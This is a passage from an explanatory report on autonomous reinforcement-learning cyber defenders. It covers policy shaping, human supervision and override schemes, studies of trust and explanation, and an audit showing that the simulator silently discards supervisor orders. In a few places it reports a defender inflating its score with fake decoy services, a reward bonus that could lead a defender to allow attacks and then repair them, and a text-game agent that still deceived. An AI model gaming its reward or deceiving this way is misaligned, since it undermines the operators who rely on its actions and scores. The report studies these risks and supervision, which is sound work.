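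A Pareto-conditioned network is a single policy that takes target scores as input, so that an operator can set how much defense and how much access they want. After 48 hours of training, it produced much the same results whatever targets the researchers gave it. The method learns from the total scores of past episodes, and in a game this random it can't separate the effect of good decisions from luck.

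In CAGE 2, the only services a defender can start are decoys, so it can apparently raise its user-access score by opening fake services that no employee needs. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from decoys rather than better service.

### Mixing two policies while the defender runs

Researchers at Kitware, an American research company, took a different approach. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, leave the trained policy alone and change how the defender uses it. At each step they mix its action probabilities with those of a second policy, built from the predicted effects of each action on the operator's priority:

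π = (1 − α) π_RL + α π_align

π_RL is the policy trained on the CAGE reward, and π_align is the alignment policy. The operator sets α between 0 and 1. At 0 the trained policy has full control, and at 1 the alignment policy does.

The alignment policy needs no training. It scores each action on the chosen priority, measures the distance d between that score and the best attainable one, and gives the action a probability proportional to e^(−d).

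Suppose the priority is confidentiality, an intruder is on the database server, and the defender has three choices. Restoring the database gets the best attainable score, 3, so its distance is 0. Placing a decoy elsewhere and monitoring the network both score 0, so their distances are 3. The alignment policy gives restoring a weight of e^0 = 1 and each of the others a weight of e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, so it restores the database 91 percent of the time. The trained policy, which gets no reward for protecting the database, favors the decoy.

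| Action | π_RL | π_align | Mix at α = 0.2 | Mix at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the database server | 5% | 91% | 22% | 65% |
| Place a decoy elsewhere | 75% | 4.5% | 61% | 26% |
| Monitor the network | 20% | 4.5% | 17% | 9% |

For the first row at α = 0.7, the calculation is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 91 ≈ 65. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.7 makes a *Restore* about three times as likely at the next step.

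However, the mix chooses between the two policies by weighted chance rather than finding a compromise between them. Because neither policy takes the other into account, the trained policy may place a decoy on a machine that the alignment policy resets a moment later, erasing the decoy.

### How the scores work

The scores come from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025), which added three critical servers to a CAGE 2 network: authentication, database and web. The scores are the number of successful attacks on each server multiplied by a cost. Mujtaba and colleagues assign the authentication and database servers to confidentiality, the authentication and web servers to integrity, and all three to availability.

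The resilience drop is the weighted sum of the three priorities. It measures total damage to the critical servers, so lower is better. Mujtaba and colleagues give confidentiality a weight of 0.6 and the other two priorities 0.2 each. An attack on the authentication server therefore counts as 1.0, one on the database as 0.8, and one on the website as 0.4.

Cadet and colleagues used these scores only to judge defenders. They scored the same recorded attack three times, first with equal weights, then with a weight of 0.8 on availability, and then with double the penalty for attacks on the authentication server. Their PPO defender scored better in the third case than in the first because the attacker had mostly hit the website.

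Mujtaba and colleagues steer a defender by reversing the scores to credit actions that prevent or repair an attack on a relevant server. But repairing a server with *Restore* earns credit under availability as well as confidentiality. The three priorities differ mainly in which servers they cover, and much less in how they value downtime. The experiment therefore largely leaves out the conflict over restoring the database on payday. It mostly tests whether a defender can divide its effort between the critical servers and the rest of the network.

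### Switching when a critical server is hit

A high α protects the critical servers but neglects everything else, even when nobody is attacking those servers. The adaptive version therefore sets α to 1 for any step in which the defender's observation shows a successful attack on a server relevant to the chosen priority, and to 0 otherwise. The defender switches between the two policies and never blends them.

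If the attacker hits the database at step 40, the defender sees it at step 41, switches to the alignment policy and probably restores the server. The trained policy takes over again once the defender no longer observes a compromise. The defender always reacts one step late, so Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching policies at early signs of compromise instead.

The rule adapts to the attack, but the operator still has to choose whether to prioritize confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each defender in the experiments kept one priority for the whole episode. Changing the priority partway through should be easy, since it only requires different scores, but the Kitware team did not report testing this.

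### What the defenders gained and gave up

The team trained five PPO defenders with different seeds and ran each for 100 episodes. It used two wandering attackers, one targeting the critical servers and the other the operational server. Three versions of B-line, none of which appeared in training, went straight for the servers tied to one priority.

For comparison, the team trained defenders with reward shaping, which gave them a bonus of λ points, up to 3, for each action that served the priority. The table shows results on the 16-host network against the wandering attacker that targets the critical servers.

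| Defender | CAGE reward, confidentiality | Resilience drop, confidentiality | CAGE reward, availability | Resilience drop, availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only | −3,199 | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| PPO alone | −588 | 0.61 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.29 | −1,947 | 0.15 |
| Alignment policy only, α = 1 | −3,648 | 0.27 | −5,492 | 0.09 |
| Adaptive | −970 | 0.28 | −1,842 | 0.08 |
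| Reward shaping, λ = 3 | −723 | 0.27 | −1,146 | 0.01 |

With confidentiality as the priority, an even mix halves the damage and lowers the CAGE reward by about 400 points. Raising α from there to 1 lowers the reward by another 2,650 points and barely reduces the damage further. Mujtaba and colleagues found that on every network they tried, the reward falls slowly as α first increases and steeply near the end. Against this attacker, they put the bend in the curve at α between 0.75 and 0.79. At α = 1, the defender scored worse on the CAGE reward than one that only watched.

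Under confidentiality, damage of about 0.27 remains, as expected from the weights, because the defender protects the authentication and database servers but the attacker can still hit the website. Under integrity, the defender leaves the database unprotected, which counts twice as much as the website, and the drop at α = 1 was 0.51. An operator who chose integrity would have reduced total damage only slightly.

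The adaptive defender did a little better than the even mix on every measure in the table. Its clearest advantage appeared when the attacker ignored the critical servers. Because its protection switches on only when needed, it averaged −731 in that case with confidentiality as the priority, almost the same as PPO alone at −729. The defender with α = 1 averaged −2,964.

Reward shaping did even better on this small network. Its bonus resembles the invented malware example from the first section, because a defender could let attacks happen and collect points for repairing the damage. The low damage under availability suggests that the defender did not do this.

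### The collapse on larger networks

The team then repeated the experiment with 31, 46 and 61 hosts, which raised the number of critical servers from three to twelve and the number of possible actions from 178 to 673. Reward shaping's alignment score, the share of steps at which the defender chose an action that served its priority, fell almost to zero. The table compares reward shaping with the adaptive defender against the same attacker.

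| Hosts | Reward shaping: alignment, confidentiality | Reward shaping: alignment, availability | Reward shaping: drop, confidentiality | Reward shaping: drop, availability | Adaptive: drop, confidentiality | Adaptive: drop, availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 46 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
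| 61 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

When availability was the priority, the defender trained with the bonus protected the critical servers at 61 hosts no better than one trained without it. When confidentiality was the priority, the alignment score collapsed but the damage hardly rose, perhaps because a few well-timed repairs were enough. Mujtaba and colleagues think the bonus became too rare or too small relative to the other rewards as the network grew. They gave defenders more training on the larger networks but didn't raise the bonus above λ = 3, so a larger bonus might fix the problem.

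The alignment scores of the mixed policies stayed at about 0.5 for α = 0.5 and 1.0 for α = 1 on all four networks. This is weaker evidence of scaling than it looks, because PPO alone never chose an aligned action and the alignment policy always did. An even mix of the two therefore has to score about 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on a network of any size.

The damage figures are better evidence, and they favor the adaptive defender. But with availability as the priority at 61 hosts, it averaged −17,074 on the CAGE reward, worse than both PPO alone (−2,358) and a defender that only monitored (−9,248). A security team using it would protect twelve servers but give up most of the rest of the network.

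The size of these losses is also hard to explain. Under the published reward formula, a defender on the 61-host network can lose at most 72 points a step, or 36,000 in 500 steps, even if every machine counts as a compromised server. But the defender with α = 1 and availability as its priority averaged −47,764. The simulator must be subtracting points for something the formula leaves out. Comparisons between defenders should still hold, but the exact rate at which reward trades off against protection may not.

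### What the experiment took for granted

PPO alone gave the critical servers no protection because the researchers had deliberately removed them from its reward to keep the two objectives separate. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether an operator can add a priority that the designers left out. It provides little evidence about defenders whose designers included those servers in the reward from the start, as most would, and the improvement over PPO would probably be smaller for them.

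Each network size also had its own separately trained PPO defender, so policy shaping avoids retraining when priorities change but not when the network changes.

Steering a defender this way depends on accurately predicting the effects of its actions. In the simulator, the researchers know which servers matter and can calculate how each action affects them. An earlier Kitware study of text-based games, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), had to use trained classifiers instead, and reports that they were right about 89 percent of the time. An agent steered away from deception with α = 1 still deceived 65 percent as often as an agent acting at random. With access to the true labels, an agent deceived 34 percent as often as the random one.

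Errors could matter more on a network, because the adaptive rule hands over full control whenever it detects an attack on a critical server. If a rule like Kitware's relied on alerts as unreliable as those in CAGE 4, it would spend much of its time repairing healthy servers. Each *Restore* would cause an outage, which an operator who chose availability wanted to avoid.

No working operators took part in either study. Researchers chose the objectives, the weights and the values of α, and it isn't clear that a security team could use α sensibly under pressure. Setting α to 0.5 reduced CAGE reward by about 400 points under confidentiality and about 1,360 under availability, and an operator couldn't predict that without a table like the ones above. The Co-op's managers had to think about more concrete questions, such as which stores to supply first, since customers on some Scottish islands had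 no other shop nearby. Its legal services business put urgent cases ahead of new clients. Somebody would have to translate those decisions into scores for individual servers before either method could use them.

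## How do people supervise an autonomous defender?

The Co-op's managers decided themselves when to cut off part of their network. A company with a learned defender has to decide in advance which actions it may take without asking. Even a defender with the right priorities can be wrong about where the intruder is. A person who checks its decisions can catch some of those mistakes, but checking takes time.

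### One server, four arrangements

Suppose an online shop's order server starts contacting an address it has never contacted before. The defender's policy favors isolating the server, which would cut off an intruder but also stop the shop from taking orders. The traffic may be harmless, because the shop's payment supplier may have moved to a new address.

The shop could allow the defender only to recommend. An analyst then investigates and isolates the server by hand, so the analyst has to judge the evidence and know how to disconnect the machine safely. There is no set time limit, but the analyst has to act before the intruder does damage. Bad advice does little harm if the analyst ignores it, but the shop could lose its customer database if nobody reads a good recommendation.

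Under an approval rule, the defender prepares to isolate the server and waits for an analyst to approve. The analyst no longer needs to know how to carry out the isolation, but still has to judge the evidence and know what the shop loses without the server. The analyst has to decide before the intruder reaches the next machine, without knowing how long that will take. Wrongly approving the isolation stops sales, and wrongly refusing it or not answering leaves the intruder in place.

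Under a veto rule, the defender announces that it will isolate the server in two minutes unless somebody objects. The analyst needs only one good reason to stop it, such as an email from the payment supplier. This works much like approval while an attentive analyst is at the desk. If nobody answers, the server goes offline, whereas under an approval rule it would stay connected.

Finally, the defender could act alone, and a person could review its action afterward. The reviewer needs a record of what the defender observed and a quick way to reconnect the server. If the defender disconnects the server by mistake, the shop loses orders until someone notices. Reviewing afterward suits isolating a machine better than wiping it, because the reviewer may not be able to recover deleted files.

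### When is approval worth the wait?

Suppose three in ten such alarms are real, roughly the rate in the CAGE 4 audit. Assume, for illustration, that an unnecessary isolation costs the shop $20,000 and a successful intrusion costs $200,000. Over ten alarms, a defender that isolates the server every time stops all three intruders but makes seven unnecessary isolations, which cost $140,000.

A perfect analyst would prevent all seven but needs ten minutes for each decision. If q is the chance that a real intruder succeeds within those ten minutes, the delay costs an average of 3 × q × $200,000. Approval is cheaper when

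600,000 q < 140,000, or q < 0.23

An imperfect analyst might approve one in five of the unnecessary isolations and reject one in ten of the necessary ones. Those mistakes cost $88,000 before counting the cost of any delay, so requiring approval is cheaper only if q is below about 0.10. If the analyst approves everything, the shop would do better to let the defender act alone, because the review prevents no unnecessary isolations and still delays the response to every intruder by ten minutes.

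The value of q depends on the attack. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) describes malware that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of its 2022 invasion, which deleted files that computers need to start. Security companies analyzed it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and a month later the malware was still disabling computers. Other intrusions leave defenders more time, because large files take a while to copy out of a network and even an automated attacker may move slowly to avoid detection.

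### People in the defender's place

Cleotilde Gonzalez's research group at Carnegie Mellon University has measured how well people do the defender's job themselves. Prebot, Du and Gonzalez turned a CAGE-style network of four computers and three servers into a browser game for *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (2023). The player can monitor the network or analyze, clean or restore one machine at a time.

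The team recruited 120 people online and randomly assigned each to face either the direct attacker, B-line, or the wandering one, Meander. After two short practice rounds, everyone played seven 25-step episodes with no time limit. Their bonus payment depended on the score.

| Average per episode | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Points lost by a player who does nothing | 160 | 100 |
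| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps to recover the operational server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

B-line did more damage than the other attacker, but it would also have done more against a passive player. Against each attacker, the players lost about 35 percent of what a passive player would have lost.

Players improved with practice only against B-line. Prebot and colleagues think B-line's short, consistent route made it easier to predict. Players who faced it learned to block it before it reached the operational server, but they got no faster at recovering the server once B-line had reached it.

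Across both groups, players who took more proactive actions lost fewer points, with a correlation of 0.66. This figure overstates the benefit of acting proactively, because the researchers classified actions as proactive partly by whether they prevented a compromise or repeated an earlier success. Nearly half of the players' actions were monitoring and analysis, which don't stop an attacker directly.

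Only 12 of the 120 players had more than five years' experience and a relevant master's degree. Those with stronger security backgrounds did slightly worse, apparently because they spent too many turns on *Analyze*. Their caution might be more useful at work. The game had no simulated users, so all the activity on the screen came from the attacker. A supervisor on a real network has to separate intrusions from false alarms, which this experiment didn't test.

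Sessions averaged 47 minutes, including the instructions and a survey, and each player took 195 actions, so an action took under 15 seconds on average. Lohn and colleagues timed a CybORG defender at about one millisecond per decision. The difference matters less when the defender acts more slowly, as in Du and Kiekintveld's emulated network. But the players were choosing moves in a seven-machine game, and an analyst who has to investigate a server would need much longer.

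*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) compares the same 120 people with a program designed to imitate human learning. The program stores past situations, actions and results, and chooses the action that worked best in similar situations. Forty copies of it played 2,000 episodes in each condition. Like the people, the copies started badly against B-line and improved more against it than against Meander, but the people improved in far fewer episodes. A program like this could eventually help predict what a supervisor will do, but the paper compares average scores and leaves the prediction of individual decisions for later work.

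### Trusting an agent too much or too little

A supervisor can approve a defender's mistakes by relying on it too much, or reject its good decisions by relying on it too little. The CAGE 4 audit gives an idea of how hard it would be to avoid both errors. By its stricter standard, a supervisor whose approval was required would have to refuse about 42 of KEEP's 77 *Restores* in an average episode and allow the other 35.

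Most evidence about what builds trust comes from tasks other than cyber defense. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* studies a game in which people protect cities from falling missiles with the help of an agent that aims for them. Some agents aimed well and others badly, and their errors either followed a pattern or varied at random. Players could override the agent at any moment. They trusted predictable agents more and performed better with them. One likely reason is that a player can correct for an agent that always aims too far to the left.

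Learned cyber defenders that sample their actions lack that kind of predictability. Running KEEP in greedy mode would make it more predictable but much worse at defending, so its developers would have to retrain or redesign it to give supervisors a defender that is both predictable and effective.

Supervisors also need to know which agent to distrust. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) uses a game to study how people misjudge which of several AI agents caused an error when the outcome arrives late. A supervisor in CAGE 4 would face a similar problem, because there are five defenders and intrusions may take many steps to cause harm.

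Human direction can also hold an agent back. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) follows 41 participants in a hacking contest who used an AI assistant, and tests autonomous agents on the same challenges. The language-model agents that directed their own work beat most of the human teams and came second overall. This is good evidence that human direction can limit an agent, but it doesn't show that a company should let a defender disconnect its servers unsupervised, because the agents were attacking practice targets, where a wrong guess wastes a few minutes.

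### What an explanation needs to do

An explanation could help a supervisor recognize which of the agent's decisions to reject. Revell (2023), in *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?*, summarizes British defense research on such explanations. One team concluded that explanations given step by step during an incident need a different design from those given afterward. In the online shop, an analyst with two minutes to veto a decision needs the main evidence and the likely effect on orders, while a reviewer the next morning can replay the whole incident.

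The team found three methods useful for explaining why a defender acted: replaying the scenario, calculating Shapley values (the method behind SHAP), and splitting the expected reward into its parts. For the order server, the last method might show that isolation has an expected benefit of six points for preventing damage and an expected penalty of three points for lost service. An analyst who knows today is the busiest shopping day of the year could see that the penalty is too low. Users also wanted to see the context and possible remedies.

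The policy's own probabilities are a poor substitute for an estimate of how likely an intrusion is, because they describe how often the defender would choose each action given the same observation. A defender trained with a low penalty for outages might give isolation a probability of 80 percent even when the evidence of an intrusion is weak.

Revell also warns that evaluators need to judge the quality of an agent's explanations separately from the quality of the agent. For example, another project in the same program built a model to identify malicious insiders. Its interface was clear and let users question individual results, but the model was bad at telling malicious users from innocent ones. If evaluators had asked only whether people liked the explanations, they could have approved a tool that accused the wrong employees.

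Explanations can also help attackers. Another project studied how an attacker might use a model's explanations to reconstruct its training data. The best combination of countermeasures increased the reconstruction error by about 33 percent, which makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

### Seeing more than the reward curve

Developers usually monitor training by plotting the total reward per episode. In CAGE 2, a score of −20 could come from 20 unnecessary *Restores* on a healthy network, or from one disruption of the operational server and several smaller losses. The plot would look the same in both cases, although the difference would matter a great deal to a factory manager.

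*CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a web tool that shows a defender's behaviour as well as its reward. The tool trains a defender in CybORG, stores every step and draws three charts. The first is the usual reward curve. The second shows the defender's actions in order, which reveals a defender that keeps repeating the same move. The third shows how often the defender used each action in an episode, which can expose a collapsed policy, meaning one that has settled on very few actions whatever happens.

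The user can also open any step and compare two diagrams of the network. One shows what the defender believes about each machine, and the other shows its actual state. If the defender restores a healthy server, the diagrams help the user tell whether it had wrong information or made a bad choice with good information. More detection tools might fix wrong information, while bad choices require a different reward or more training.

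CybORGView is more useful to developers than to supervisors because it works only after training has finished, and its most informative view requires the true state of the network, which a security team never has during an attack. Tholl and colleagues designed it for people without expertise in reinforcement learning but report no user tests, so its effect on users' understanding or trust is unknown.

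### VIRA and the non-expert operator

Some systems have no security analyst nearby. The Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA) is a British prototype built by Exalens to give "first aid" to equipment in the field. It uses reinforcement learning to choose a containment action, then either triggers the action or recommends it to an operator who isn't a security expert. This is meant to hold off the attacker until specialists can make a full repair.

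VIRA's developers trained it in a simulator that translates alerts from different systems into one fixed set of categories, so that the same policy can work on different networks. They then tested it against a real attack on a physical testbed with internet-connected sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. The attacker set up a remote-control channel, scanned the network and tried to guess remote login passwords.

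VIRA responded automatically at each of the three stages by blocking a particular kind of traffic from the offending machine. The developers judged all three responses suitable and comparable to those of a human defender. Blocks this narrow are good candidates for automation because a mistaken one interrupts a few connections but leaves the machine otherwise working.

In two of the three stages, however, VIRA dismissed the alert before it blocked the traffic. That did no harm when the second action followed at machine speed. An operator who received the same two actions as recommendations might have stopped after the first, assuming the danger was over.

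The trial tested automatic response, so it doesn't show whether a non-expert can judge VIRA's advice. A non-expert operator probably can't tell whether an alert is real, but may well know that the robot is in the middle of a job and can't lose its connection for the next ten minutes. Asking the operator about the robot's work would make better use of their knowledge than asking them to approve a block on a numbered port.

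### How much control do policy researchers want people to keep?

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* is the main policy report on the subject. The Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote it jointly, so their two editions represent one position. The report draws on interviews with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and the law.

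Lohn and colleagues argue that a defender loses its speed advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. They also point out that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval. They propose a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars, set separately for each kind of action according to its complexity and the harm a mistake would do. For example, the online shop might let the defender block a connection on its own but require approval to isolate the order server.

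They want operators to be able to redirect or stop the defender, see what is happening on the network, and check a record of its decisions and reasons. But they leave open exactly how much autonomy each action should get, whether an emergency could justify more, and whether some actions should always need a person's permission.

CSET's edition describes a long-term vision in which autonomous defenders make high-stakes decisions within authorized limits, and people act as "choreographers, examiners, coaches and auditors." According to a footnote, most of the people consulted saw partial autonomy as a necessary step toward that vision. The disagreement is therefore more about how long people should keep approving individual actions than about whether they should have a role now.

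*Adapt and Overcome* suggests another approach, in which teams set an agent's autonomy according to how formal and predictable the current phase of work is. The study showed 103 participants ten imagined incident-response situations involving an AI teammate and interviewed 22 of them. Participants might feel differently after working with a real AI teammate. If agents get more freedom during predictable work, they would have the least during an unfamiliar attack, when waiting for approval may be most dangerous.

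Supervision also takes staff time. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* maps 29 functions of a security operations center and finds that many already require slow thinking, close attention or group decisions. It proposes adding oversight of AI agents as a thirtieth function. A company that buys a defender to relieve its analysts would have to subtract the hours they spend supervising it from the hours it saves.

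*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that 85.7 percent of 35 defensive systems built from language models kept some form of human approval, compared with 17.0 percent of 47 offensive ones. The survey attributes the gap to developers' concern for safety and accountability, since quarantining a machine can disrupt an organization.

The figures come from the systems' designs, not from observing people use them. Shahriar and colleagues counted every system below full autonomy as having an approval gate, including five defensive systems that only make recommendations and so take no actions for a person to approve. The survey is good evidence of what developers of language-model agents consider acceptable, but it doesn't cover defenders trained by reinforcement learning or show that approval gates catch mistakes.

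### The missing evidence from security teams

The closest study to real operations took place at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022. Blakely, Billings and colleagues gave a prototype defense agent to three randomly chosen teams out of six (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). Each team had to monitor a simulated power grid, complete its own objectives and stop the other teams from completing theirs. The evaluation relied partly on participants' own reports.

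With only six teams, even if the three assisted teams took the top three places, that would be weak evidence that the agent helped. It would happen one time in 20 if the agent made no difference, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six.

Larger studies have used people outside security teams. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 software and IT workers recruited online each played 40 rounds against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, choosing one point in the network to defend per round. The researchers caution that the experiment can't replace a long-term study of a working security team.

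No such study of a team supervising a learned defender appears to exist, perhaps because nobody has put one into production. It is therefore unknown how often analysts would approve a wrong isolation, or how long they would take to answer at night. Overreliance would probably build up over weeks of mostly correct decisions, so a session of 40 rounds is too short to measure it.

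## What happens when a supervisor overrides the agent?

When a supervisor overrides a defender, the defender may never carry out the new order. Rice and colleagues found in their audit of CAGE 4 that the simulator silently discards many such orders. They had built software to measure what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender, and for the first month it sent orders without checking whether the defender was free to act. Correcting this overturned or weakened three of their conclusions about supervision.

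### How an order disappears

An action in CAGE 4 can take several steps, and a *Restore* takes five. Under TTCP's rules, agents must wait for an action to finish before they start another. If a defender is given a new order while an action is in progress, the simulator drops the order without returning an error. The maintainers confirmed in April 2024 that this is intended.

Suppose one defender guards a mail server and a database server. At step 10 it starts restoring the mail server. At step 12 the supervisor finds an intruder on the database server and orders a *Restore* there. An action that starts at step t and takes d steps finishes at step t + d − 1. A *Restore* takes 5 steps, so the supervisor expects the database server to be clean at step 12 + 5 − 1 = 16.

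| Step | What happens | Action in the simulator's record | Status returned to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The defender starts restoring the mail server | *Sleep* | In progress |
| 12 | The supervisor orders a *Restore* of the database server, and the simulator discards the order | *Sleep* | In progress |
| 14 | The *Restore* of the mail server finishes | *Restore*, mail server | True |

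The status at step 12 refers to the mail server, but a supervisor could easily read it as progress on the database. The status then changes to "true" at step 14, which looks like success. The CAGE Challenge organizers' tutorial *Taking an Action* lists four possible values (true, false, unknown and in progress), none of which means that the simulator discarded an order.

A careful supervisor could notice the mistake at step 14 because the result includes the machine's name, as the sample output in CAGE Challenge's *Restore* tutorial shows. But the tutorial shortens *Restore* to one step, so a developer who learns from it won't encounter a busy defender.

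The simulator's log doesn't show whether the supervisor gave the order, because the entries for steps 10 to 14 would be the same either way. A long action is always logged as a run of *Sleeps* followed by the action itself, as in the sample log of an attacker's slow scan in CAGE Challenge's *Agents*.

The defender is free again at step 15. If the supervisor gave a new order then, the database server would be clean by step 19. But a supervisor who thinks the job is done may turn to other problems. If the next order comes at step 44, 32 steps after the first, the server stays compromised until step 48, which gives the intruder 29 extra steps.

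The simulator also deducts one point for every *Restore* it receives, including those it discards. In this example the defender loses two points for one reset. Rice and colleagues confirmed this by sending four *Restores* to busy defenders. The defenders lost a point each time, and none of the orders changed what they did. Other discarded orders lead to no deduction, since *Restore* is the only defensive action with a penalty.

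People who play the game by hand may lose actions in the same way. The organizers provide a program that lets a person pick a defender's actions from a menu, and its sample code asks for a new action at every step. Placing a decoy takes two steps, so someone who chooses to place one at the first prompt would apparently lose the action they choose at the second.

### Why the released defenders avoid the fault

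KEEP and H-MARL Expert don't normally send orders while they are busy. H-MARL Expert's code allows only *Sleep* during a long action, and KEEP's code skips the decision. Both checks depend on the "in progress" status, which TTCP leaves out of the list of numbers it provides for training. A defender trained on those numbers alone would have to track how long its actions take.

When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL Expert's check, its average score fell from −136.43 to −282.41, even though its defenders carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. The entire 145.98-point drop came from penalties for *Restores* that never ran. KEEP's score fell by 99.58 points without its check, again entirely because of such penalties.

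The check may also affect what a defender learns. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of KEEP networks from scratch, with the check on for one network in each pair and off for the other. The networks trained without the check scored higher in all four pairs after 100 rounds of training, but lower in all four from 200 rounds on. By 400 rounds they averaged −707.6, compared with −457.8 for those trained with it, even though both groups were tested with the check on.

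With only four pairs, all of them would point the same way by chance one time in eight. The cause is also uncertain, because the check changes both which steps the network learns from and which decisions get credit for a reward.

None of this protects a supervisor's orders. An override goes directly to the simulator and bypasses the defender's check.

### A supervisor that always knows where the attacker is

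To measure the harm from discarded orders, Rice and colleagues used a script as the supervisor. The script read the true state of the network and ordered *Restores* of machines where the attacker was present. It left at least 32 steps between orders to the same defender.

The experiment compared two ways of delivering the orders. With immediate delivery, the script sent an order as soon as it found a target, even if the defender was busy. With idle delivery, the script made a decision only when the defender was free, so every order reached a defender that could act on it.

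Against Wrecker, the disruption-focused attacker, only 60.5 percent of the immediate orders ran on KEEP and 35.8 percent on H-MARL Expert. With idle delivery, about 99 percent ran on each. The rest were probably given too late in the episode to finish.

H-MARL Expert missed more orders than KEEP mainly because its defenders were busy 52.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent for KEEP's. If the supervisor had sent orders at random times, H-MARL Expert's defenders would have been free for 47.1 percent of them, but only 35.8 percent got through. This is likely because the supervisor gives orders during intrusions, when the defenders are already responding.

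The table shows average scores over the same 100 scenarios. The last two columns show the improvement from immediate to idle delivery and how much of that improvement comes from fewer *Restore* charges.

| Defender and attacker | No supervisor | Immediate | Idle | Gain from idle delivery | Charge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, standard | −187.32 | −200.16 | −174.83 | 25.3 | 11.9 |
| H-MARL Expert, standard | −136.43 | −160.69 | −133.09 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
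| KEEP, Wrecker | −1,115.65 | −663.38 | −490.72 | 172.7 | 11.8 |
| H-MARL Expert, Wrecker | −842.76 | −744.22 | −427.96 | 316.3 | 20.9 |

Against the standard attacker, the charge accounts for 47 percent of KEEP's gain and 75 percent of H-MARL Expert's. The remaining 7.0 points of H-MARL Expert's gain are small enough to be a counting error, because the count can miss a *Restore* that is still running when an episode ends. Against Wrecker, the charge accounts for only about 7 percent of either gain. Most of the rest comes from damage that the idle orders prevented. Wrecker keeps returning to machines it already controls, so each missed *Restore* does more harm.

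With orders delivered immediately against the standard attacker, both defenders scored worse than they did with no supervisor, even though the supervisor always knew where the attacker was. KEEP's drop is within the noise. Leaving out the charges, the supervisor's orders improved KEEP's result by 24.0 points and H-MARL Expert's by 21.7. Supervision had reduced the damage, but a team that looked only at the scores would have concluded that it made things worse.

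The perfect-information rule from an earlier section, which raised KEEP's precision, was this script without the 32-step gap, run against the standard attacker. With immediate delivery, it gave about 402 orders per episode, of which 74 ran, and the average score was −520.29. With idle delivery, the average was −192.84. The defenders carried out the same actions under both delivery modes in all 100 episodes, so the 327-point difference consists entirely of charges.

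Repeating an order until it runs therefore protects the network just as well as waiting until the defender is free. This suggests that the damage in the main experiment came from the long wait after each discarded order, when the script did not repeat the order, like a supervisor who believes it worked. A supervisor who checked the machine again a few steps later would lose much less.

### Which defender is easier to direct?

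Before they found the fault, Rice and colleagues had concluded that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct than KEEP. With immediate delivery, the supervisor recovered 48.7 percent of the extra points KEEP loses to Wrecker but only 14.0 percent of those H-MARL Expert loses.

With idle delivery, the shares rose to 67.3 and 58.7 percent, with overlapping margins of error. Rice and colleagues also compared the defenders with the hand-written rule that had contained Wrecker by itself, using the true state. The supervisor closed 74.3 percent of the gap to that rule for KEEP and 73.0 percent for H-MARL Expert. The apparent difference between the two designs came mostly from how often their defenders were busy when an order arrived.

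A second conclusion was about timing. Rice and colleagues let KEEP's supervisor issue 77 orders per episode as fast as it found targets, then compared this burst with orders spaced at least 32 steps apart. The spaced orders seemed much more effective, gaining 8.3 points each compared with 3.1 for the burst. But only 14.6 of the 77 burst orders ran, compared with 30.1 of the 52.7 spaced ones, and the simulator also deducted points for about 62 burst *Restores* that never happened.

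Idle delivery spreads orders out to match the defender's free moments. With it, 70.6 of 71 burst orders ran, and the burst scored 162.9 points better than the spaced orders. Each order that ran was worth a similar amount, 11.2 points for the burst and 13.3 for the spaced orders. These results remove the evidence that a supervisor should hold back, but they don't show that rapid orders are best, because the burst orders didn't reach the defender in rapid succession.

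The fault also made decoys look harmful. Rice and colleagues supervised two hand-written defenders against Wrecker, one that placed decoys and one that didn't. When the supervisor's orders were delivered immediately, the decoy defender scored 243.6 points worse than the other. Placing decoys kept it busy, so only 26.4 of the supervisor's 58.9 orders ran, compared with 39.3 of 55.9 for the other defender. The simulator also discarded most of the decoys that the decoy defender tried to place, along with other actions the defender chose itself.

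With idle delivery, the gap shrank to 40.7 points. The decoy defender still did worse on average, but it won 41 of the 100 episodes, so the evidence against decoys is now fairly weak.

### A supervisor who has only alerts

These gains depended on perfect information, so they are a poor guide to what a person could achieve. Rice and colleagues tested another script that chose its targets from the defenders' alerts. It had the same limit of 77 orders, and its orders were also delivered immediately. Against Wrecker, it improved KEEP's average by only 35 points, compared with 241 for the burst that used the true state. Runs of KEEP against Wrecker with identical settings differ by up to 89 points, so the alerts may not have helped.

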